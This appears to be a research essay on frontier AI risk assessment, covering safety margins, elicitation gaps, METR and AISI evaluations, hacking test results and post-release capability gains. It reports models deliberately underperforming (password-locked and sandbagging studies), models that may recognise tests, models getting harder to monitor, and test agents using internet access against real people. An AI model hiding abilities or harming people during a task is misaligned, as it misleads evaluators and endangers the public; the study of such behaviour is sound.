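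Low scores partly reflect how new the field is. Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They found that a company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would score 54%, so companies could make their frameworks much better using existing practices. The scores date from December 2025, before the EU could enforce the Code, and some companies have probably improved their frameworks since then.

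### Who chooses the margin, and on what evidence

The developer chooses the margin, and loses money if the system fails. In the worked example, the system passes if the assessor allows for a twofold gain (0.04) and fails if she allows for a fourfold one (0.08). Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the risk falls on the public. But if a regulator sets the limit and lets the developer choose the margin, the developer makes much of that decision.

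Supporters can reply that choosing a margin doesn't require predicting the gain exactly. With an estimate of 0.02 and a limit of 0.05, it is enough to judge whether the risk could plausibly grow by more than 2.5 times during the period. Past gains after release are evidence for this judgment, as is the developer's own record. If a company's last six reviews each found that the risk had at least tripled since the previous review, a margin of 2.5 is too small, and an outsider can point this out. This evidence should improve with each review, whereas no such record exists for setting an allowance for completely unknown dangers.

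Checking still requires staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 in July. A year earlier, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone. The AI Office also has outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Even so, campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding obligations still rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

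### If nobody notices in time

A trigger works only if someone notices it. Anthropic found one security incident about seven months after it happened, and METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Triggers may also be getting harder to notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

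The Code is weak on this point. A developer must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of a reason to, so a change it hasn't noticed doesn't trigger an update. The six-monthly report doesn't reliably solve this, because a developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, inclinations and tools haven't changed, and a developer that has missed a change will believe in good faith that the exemption applies.

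The cost of a delay is easy to calculate in the worked example. If the risk rises to 0.08 a year and four months pass before anyone notices, the expected number of extra attacks is

(0.08 − 0.02) × 4/12 = 0.02

which is as many as the original estimate allowed for a whole year. That may be tolerable for ordinary cybercrime. It is much less tolerable if a single attack could be a catastrophe.

One reply is to rely more on dates. A permission that expires after three months unless the company renews it would limit the damage from a missed trigger, because it would end even if nobody noticed a problem. The Code doesn't go this far. Another reply is to have outsiders watch continuously. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.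 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access.

That should shorten the delay, but it depends on the company's cooperation. In METR's pilot, any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently partway through, and each could redact its own private information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. A company with something to hide would be the most likely to use these options.

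### If the weights are public

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. The developer then can't recall the model or enforce conditions on tools and users, and users can remove the safeguards. In the worked example, all ten attempts a year would go ahead. The risk would be 0.1 a year on the first day and 0.4 a year, or eight times the limit, after the fourfold gain. The developer couldn't reduce it at a later review.

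An estimate for an open release therefore has to cover everything people might do with the model for as long as it is useful to them. The assessor could take the pessimistic extreme and suppose that attackers will eventually always pass the third step. That gives

10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1

successful attack a year, twenty times the limit. A much weaker model might still pass. If its chance at the third step were 0.01, the figure without any safeguard would be 0.01 a year, and it could withstand a fivefold gain.

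Supporters of open release can object that this exaggerates what the release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, one more makes little difference to them. The Code applies similar reasoning to theft, exempting a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is already public. The objection is fair for models that lag behind the best open ones, but it doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of capability. It also relies on tests to show which model is more capable.

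A developer could also publish in stages, which the Code gives as an example of a safety measure. The developer runs the model on its own computers for a while, watches what people manage to do with it, and publishes the weights later if the gains are small. The trial replaces some of the guesswork in the margin with evidence. But it may not reveal some of the largest gains, because people with their own copy can train the model further in ways the developer may not have allowed while hosting it.

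## Whether tests before release show the most a system can do

The four views differ first on how much a test before release can show. An inability argument depends most on these tests, because it works only if the model couldn't have done better on them.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, such as breaking into a test network, unless the testers made a mistake, such as setting a puzzle whose solution was in the model's training data. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Someone else may get the same model to succeed a week later.

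The elicitation gap can be written g = c − t, where c is a likely attacker's best result and t is the testers' best. In the worked example, the limit allows a chance of at most 0.25 at the third step. If the testers estimate that chance at 0.1, the system passes only if g is at most 0.15. The tests support the 0.1, but the assessor needs some other reason to believe that the gap is that small.

Testers can try to get more out of the model than any likely attacker could by giving it more help. If the model still fails at a task, the assessor has an upper bound on its capability, at least in the hands of attackers with fewer resources than the testers. This standard is hard to meet because attackers may have months, while testers often have two weeks.

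The tasks must also be hard enough for the model to fail some of them, since a perfect score doesn't show the limit of its ability. The failures must also come from inability, but models with safety training often refuse dangerous requests, and a careless tester could mistake a refusal for inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tested only Fable on those tasks might conclude that the model lacked an ability that Mythos would readily show.

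### From a failed test to a claim about harm

Even when a failure is genuine, the assessor still has to connect it to the world outside the test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three common ways to do this, each with its own assumption.

A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new one is safe enough too. This inference is sound only if the earlier judgement was right and the testers drew out the new model's abilities as fully as they did the old one's. The method also can't be used for the most capable model in the world, where it would be most useful, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

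In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify an ability the harm requires, and testers check whether the model supplies it. For a novice attempting a biological weapon, the bottleneck might be practical laboratory skill. If the model can't supply that skill, the risk stays low even if everyone has access to the model. This method saves a lot of testing, but it fails if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck or the model can help someone find a way around it.

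A threat simulation avoids the assumption about bottlenecks. Novices work through a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how many succeed. The testers must instead assume that the volunteers are about as skilled and persistent as real attackers. Small trials also have wide margins of error. If 3 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, the difference is 5 percentage points, but a rough 95% range runs from −15 to +25, so a developer couldn't honestly report this as a finding of no effect.

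### Getting more out of a model

Capability elicitation usually starts with prompts because they are easy to change. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several forms to check that the score reflects the model's knowledge rather than the tester's wording. Better prompts mostly bring out knowledge and reasoning that a poorly worded prompt would miss. They help less with a task that requires fifty steps and a working connection to another computer.

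How well a model can attack a network depends on the tools it is given. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far they got in such an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos came first with 80. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with extra attack software, and the result undermined the ranking. The score of 13 was a fair measurement of Sonnet 5 without that software, but it would have been a poor basis for saying what an attacker could do with the model.

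Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy testing tool, lets users change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the difference. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department says this reveals the boundaries of the model's capability, but it does so only for the set-up in use. Using the two features together is more informative, because a tester who finds the failure point under ten different set-ups learns how much it varies.

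A model that fails a task once may also succeed on a later attempt. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If its true chance of finishing was 30% on each attempt, a tester who made only one attempt would have seen a failure 70% of the time, and one who made three would have seen only failures 34% of the time (0.7³). An attacker who could make ten attempts unnoticed would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

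Testers also have to limit how much computing power a model uses, usually by capping the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. AISI has assumed a cap of 2.5 million tokens when estimating how long a hacking task models can complete, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A cap can lead testers to record a failure when the model would have succeeded with more tokens. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a harder simulated network, the median solution cost $429 in model usage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A cap of $400 would have cut off at least six of the eleven completed runs, and AISI would have recorded that the model usually fails.

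Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of similar tasks, changes the model instead of the request, so it can bring out an ability that no prompt would reveal. It can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. This hardly matters for an upper bound if attackers could do the same training. If they can't, because the developer keeps the weights private, the score probably overstates what they could achieve, which is safer than understating it.

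### Hiding an ability on purpose

Nobody knows how much testers missed in an ordinary model, so some researchers have deliberately hidden an ability in a model and checked whether the usual methods recover it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one, then trained the locked model to answer like the strong model when the password came before and after the problem, and like the weak model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four in five of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, presumably so that the model wouldn't unlock for any odd sentence. Other passwords gave nearly the same results.

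The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality answers often restored it fully. It also tended to restore abilities that the answers didn't cover, including some behind a different password. When the researchers had no good answers and could only score the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) still often worked, but they warned that recovery might be unreliable in such cases.

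Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model succeeds. If a locked model succeeds by luck in one attempt in 10,000, then 1,000 attempts will produce no successes about 90% of the time. Good example answers solve this problem for tasks that experts can do, but they aren't available for abilities beyond those of the best experts, which are among the abilities a developer would most like to know about.

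Later experiments made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models whose internal processing was disrupted whenever the password was missing. Better prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. A tester who had validated a prompting method on the multiple-choice questions would therefore have been wrong to rely on it for the coding tasks.

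*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models. Training on a single correct example consistently brought out the missing performance, while prompts did not do so reliably. But the same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score didn't reliably show that a model had been underperforming.

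Results like these could put a ceiling on the gap. Suppose plain prompts give a chance of 0.05 at the third step of the worked example, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.14. If experiments show that this kind of fine-tuning recovers at least 90% of a hidden gain, the full gain is at most

0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10

and the true chance is at most 0.15, comfortably below 0.25. If the method recovers only 30%, the gain could be 0.30 and the chance 0.35, and the system fails.

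The 90% is the weak point because it would come from models in which researchers had locked a known ability in a known way. An ability that ordinary training left unused might be easier or harder to recover, and researchers would have no password to check whether they had recovered it. A failure is also weaker evidence that the ability is absent if the model recognised the test or deliberately underperformed, though neither possibility casts doubt on a success.

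### METR runs short of hard tasks

Outside evaluators often have too few hard tasks to learn much from a model's failures. In January, METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to measure a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete about half the time. Even the updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

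METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra says the estimate was noisy because there were few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. An assessor who wants to know the most a system can do needs the upper end of the interval, which was the least certain part.

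In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It did find that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. It is hard to base an upper bound on these weaknesses, because a clearer prompt or a human partner might make up for either one.

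METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from the developer, Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff, along with the trend across earlier models. METR also ran a small number of tests itself, with ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

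The assessment could still be correct, and the 212 scores may well be more informative than anything METR could have measured in ten days. But an outsider who uses a developer's scores also depends on how well the developer elicited the model's capabilities. If Anthropic's staff had missed a better way to prompt the model, all 212 scores could be too low, and the large number of benchmarks would be falsely reassuring.

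METR's own testing remained small. METR (2026) had the same ten days for Claude Opus 5.5, ran five tasks on it, and called the evaluation preliminary. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial step up on "verifiable" tasks, whose answers a computer can check. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

In November, when Kinniment and colleagues warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure, METR also extended its tests to measure somewhat higher capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer and others that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse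 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures are more useful than a run of perfect scores. If a dangerous plan needs good research judgement throughout, they are some evidence that current models can't carry it out alone. We can infer much less from them about hacking. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, so developers can train models to hack with reinforcement learning, and models have improved faster at it.

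### The hardest simulated network

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, AISI built several harder simulated networks. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company, and it has no planted route in, as The Last Ones did.

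On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168, though one run took just over five hours and about $50. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its simulated networks before.

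The result shows that the models could find a way through a fairly secure network that nobody had deliberately left open, but the conditions favoured them. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public product, or that the models would get past an alert security team.

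The result is a strong lower bound on what the models can do, but the test can't provide an upper bound because they solved the hardest network AISI had. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

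Other hacking tests do still have tasks that these models fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results on challenges that involve real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row may not show the most these models can do. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges, yet it broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones. The small number of challenges may explain some of this pattern. If the pattern is real, the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for the models, and an assessor can't assume that a model that fails at one level will fail at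 everything above it.

A developer can proceed without an upper bound by preparing for abilities it cannot rule out, as OpenAI did with Astra. Before releasing the model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit a model that might have that ability.

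In the worked example, this means setting the chance at the third step to 1. To keep within the limit, the safeguard would then have to stop 95% of attempts instead of 80%:

10 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.05

When a developer relies on a safeguard instead of on the system's inability to do something, the elicitation gap no longer affects the risk estimate. The estimate then depends on how well the safeguard works, which is hard to measure for its own reasons. A developer can only take this approach for abilities it has thought of, and doing so for all of them would be expensive.

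Tests that match the conditions of a real attack have also become more dangerous to run. In one set of cyber tests, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These controls are justified, but if a model has less access in a test than an attacker could give it, its failure in the test is weaker evidence that the attacker would fail too.

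### What would settle the question

Testers could build up a record of how large the gap turns out to be. Before a release, they would write down a ceiling for each ability, along with a date, a budget and a probability. One entry might read:

> We are 90% confident that before 30 June, nobody using $10,000 of computing power and public tools will get this version of the model past the third step more than 25% of the time.

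The testers would lodge their predictions of the most a system can do with an independent party. Other people, perhaps competing for a prize, would then try to get exactly the same version of the system to exceed those limits. Out of 20 predictions made with 90% confidence, about two should fail. If eight fail, the testers are almost certainly overconfident, since chance alone would produce that many failures less than once in a thousand times if the predictions were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because one new technique might push a system past several limits at once. Predictions about many different models would therefore be more informative than the same number about one.

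Cotra made a similar forecast for AI progress in general. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Because she had given a range, readers could see roughly how wrong she was.

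AISI's projections were also too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that newer models have since beaten its projections. Forecasters may be more likely to write about surprises than about correct predictions, so two misses in the same direction don't prove a general bias. Both misses also concern new models. To measure the elicitation gap, predictions must be about a fixed version of a model, because otherwise a better successor would count as a mistake in the original test.

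A long record of how often testers' ceilings held would help to decide between the views. If they held about as often as the testers predicted, over several generations of models, anyone making an inability argument could cite the record to support the claim about elicitation, and an assessor could use it to choose a value for g. If testers kept missing by amounts that followed no pattern, the sceptics would have the better case, because past errors wouldn't show how much margin to add.

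Developers could start by retesting old models with today's methods to find out what the release tests missed. They probably still have the weights of models whose release tests are on record. They would have to use the same tools as in the original tests, so as not to confuse a missed ability with one that a newer tool added. The study would count only the abilities that somebody later thought to look for.

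## How much tools, computing power and new uses add after release

Even a perfect test measures a model only as it was on the day of the test. A post-deployment enhancement is any gain in a released model's capabilities that doesn't come from training a new model from scratch. People can build better scaffolding, connect the model to new tools, let it use more computing power on each task, or fine-tune it. They can also find a use that nobody had tried, which doesn't change the model but may create a new way to cause harm.

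In the worked example, two attempts a year get past the safeguard and the estimate is 0.02 successes a year, well below the limit of 0.05. A better hacking tool would raise the chance at one or more steps. More computing power would let the attacker try a step again. With three independent tries at the third step, the chance of passing it rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, and the yearly figure becomes

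2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054

which is just over the limit, with the same model and the same tools. Fine-tuning could raise the chances at the steps or make the model less likely to refuse. A new use would add a route of its own, and the old calculation contains no information about its size.

### Gains measured in training compute

It's hard to compare enhancements because researchers test them on different tasks. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

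CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one.

For example, researchers fine-tuned a language model to check whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. A small model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the checker picked the best. Together they beat a much larger model that had no checker. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power, so adding the checker improved results more than increasing training computing power about 26-fold.

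Often no suitable larger model existed, so Davidson and colleagues had to fit a line to a few results. In one case, 200 times as much training compute had raised a score by 20 points, and a better way of training the checker had raised it by 8. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, the better training method was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

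Some of their other estimates were:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that searches through possible solutions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
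| A checker that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned-up scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

The cost of improving a model after release matters as much as the gain, because it limits who can do it. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, at about $50 million. Fine-tuning with 0.01% of that compute would cost $5,000, and even 1% would cost $500,000. Many organisations could therefore afford to improve such a model, not only the very few that could train one.

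The gains are less reliable than they appear in the table. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and warn that the researchers who did may have chosen benchmarks that favored their methods. The measure also exaggerates gains when extra training barely helps on a particular test, because even a modest improvement then produces a very large number. One combination of fine-tuning and voting among several answers had an estimated gain of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,200,000 on another. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. The ratio has no meaning for tasks a model can't do at all without a tool, such as browsing the web.

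Many of these techniques are also now standard, so a competent developer uses them before the release tests. The table is evidence that cheap methods can add a lot, but weaker evidence of how much they will add to a model released today.

Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to compute-equivalent gain. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.1 to the chance at the third step. A gain of 10 then raises the yearly figure from 0.02 to 0.04, and a gain of 100 raises it to 0.06. An assessor would need evidence of how training compute affects that chance, and the relationship could be very different for another dangerous ability.

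Epoch AI, a research group, has since measured compute-equivalent gains by experiment. In *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it added individual improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and calculated how much training compute each one saved. This avoids comparing unrelated models. However, the improvements were to training methods, so they help whoever trains the next model but do little for somebody using the current one.

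### One model, more tokens

Testers can measure the effect of computing power directly by keeping the model and its scaffolding the same and raising the token limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. When a model's working text grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from it.

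McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets that published tests typically allow with scores at much larger budgets. The last column shows the approximate average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
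| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. But on HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Results also varied a lot around the averages, especially on FrontierMath, where McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve problems and report a gain of 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.

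Results on hacking tasks look more like those on TerminalBench than those on HealthBench. In data AISI collected earlier, ten models attempted 71 hacking puzzles with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the cap, so an assessor can't use these results to set an upper bound on the models' performance.

Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. An attacker often gets this kind of feedback automatically, for example by trying a stolen password and seeing whether it works.

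More tokens don't always help. *SkillGenBench* (2026) tested models that wrote reusable instructions for other AI agents, with budgets from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Success rose steeply up to about 20,000 tokens and was nearly flat beyond 64,000. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), coding agents' results levelled off or declined in the longest runs, many of which were spent on repeated exploration and failed repairs.

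A model that runs out of tokens may not have been close to succeeding. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one unnamed model that failed the hacking tasks in Cybench just as it exhausted its token budget. A much larger budget made a negligible difference, although this pattern of failure would normally suggest that the cap was too low. The evaluators could only find this out by running the model for longer.

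### Scaffolding and fine-tuning

Scaffolding is harder to study because it usually also changes the number of tokens an agent uses. If an agent with a memory module solves more tasks than a plain one, the cause may be the memory or the extra tokens. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) separates these effects in web-browsing agents. When a plain agent could use a similar number of tokens on further steps, the more elaborate agents lost much of their advantage.

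Other scaffolding reduces the number of tokens an agent needs. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) presents a system of the same name that turns sequences of web actions into reusable skills. With the same limit on actions for every method, the system used 79,000 tokens per successful task, compared with 118,000 and 224,000 for two alternatives. Building the skill library took about 500 extra model calls, but the library can be reused across many tasks.

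An assessor should distinguish improvements that come from software from those that come from using more tokens, because she can test a model with more tokens before release but not with software that nobody has written yet. If most of the advantage of new scaffolding comes from extra computing power, testing with a generous token budget before release would cover much of it. The comparison of web agents gives some support to that idea, though it covers only a few kinds of scaffolding on one kind of task.

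Fine-tuning used to require specialists, but AI agents can now do some of it. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had a limited time to improve base models, which have had only their initial training. The base models averaged 7.5% across the benchmarks, and after an hour of an agent's work they averaged 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped making progress after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving its models after ten.

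These gains are modest, and base models have more room for easy improvement than finished products do. The agents are also several generations old. The cost of labour has probably changed most since 2023. Davidson and colleagues left that cost out of their estimates, and in one case people spent thousands of hours labelling data.

### Ciphers and a 270-digit number

The experiments above measure performance on tasks that researchers chose. In autumn 2026, people also used general-purpose models for jobs that benchmarks don't typically include, which gives some idea of what a release test might miss.

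One was an 1809 letter to Napoleon's general Marmont. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry reproduction of the letter from a 1969 French army journal. In about six hours, the model transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

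The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how GPT-6 Astra deciphered a coded letter of Napoleon's from 1809 in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026). The letter contained about 1,300 coded units and 155 different symbols, of which historians had already identified 33. Some symbols stood for letters and others for whole French words. The model tried large numbers of possible meanings and compared the results with patterns in French books of the period. It used simulated annealing, a standard search method that makes small random changes, keeps the ones that help and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

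Each part of this was a known technique, and Church thinks people could have done the work in principle. He told AFP that "what AI mostly brings is persistence" (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). Historians had more important problems, so the letter sat unread in an online archive. Church needed to know very little about codes or the period.

The case is therefore better described as a new use of known abilities than as a new ability. It also does not show that OpenAI's testers overlooked anything, since that would require finding a comparable task that the model had failed before release, or a prediction that it would fail. But a new use can affect risk even when every ability behind it is known. An assessor might correctly record that a model reads poor scans, writes search programs and knows old French, yet not think of combining them. Ziosi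 and colleagues similarly argue that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature because so much depends on the prompts, tools and surroundings.

The other case involved RSA, a widely used form of encryption that is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. Weis (2026) gives the factors in *RSA-896*, where anyone can check them by multiplying, and writes that he found them with Claude.

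*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors (GPUs), so he was not an ordinary customer. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting them would cost about $500,000.

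Nobody doubted that Claude could program, but the result depended on combining that ability with existing software and 1,100 GPUs. An assessor who tested Claude without the GPUs could have measured its programming ability perfectly and still had no estimate of its effect on encryption. To estimate that effect, she would also have needed to know how many people have 1,100 GPUs available.

### Whether a margin can cover the gains

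A developer can estimate capability gains after release and set a safety margin to match if those gains follow a regular pattern, but if they come in jumps, a margin based on past gains will sometimes be far too small.

The best evidence for regularity comes from token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model was still improving at the cap with

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

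which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. If that rate continues, an attacker who can afford 500 million tokens will solve about 53%. An assessor can add those ten points in advance and give a reason for them, and where the curve has gone flat she can add less.

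An evaluator would have to repeat the measurement for every model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large computing budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. An allowance for gains from extra computing could therefore be too small if it were copied from last year's model. However, newer models generally benefited less from splitting the same budget among several separate attempts.

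A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a model either always fails or always solves each of 100 tasks, and every extra million tokens lets it solve one more. Its average score then rises steadily, by one percentage point per million tokens. But if only one of the tasks is dangerous, the risk stays at zero until the model can solve that task and then jumps, and the average can't be used to predict when.

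Gains at different steps of an attack also multiply. In the worked example, doubling the chance at either the second or third step alone would keep the yearly figure within the limit, but better scaffolding that doubles both would raise it from 0.02 to 0.08, which is over the limit.

The combined effect of all enhancements is even harder to forecast. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, so that two enhancements with gains of 10x and 20x would together give less than 200x, but they didn't have the data to check. A later Alignment Forum post, *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, was an attempt to estimate how these gains accumulate over time, partly to inform risk assessment. Its main conclusion was that the data were insufficient. The researchers had to guess many inputs and rely on an ill-defined "average task". They recommended experiments on how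 enhancements combine, using tests of dangerous abilities instead of general benchmarks.

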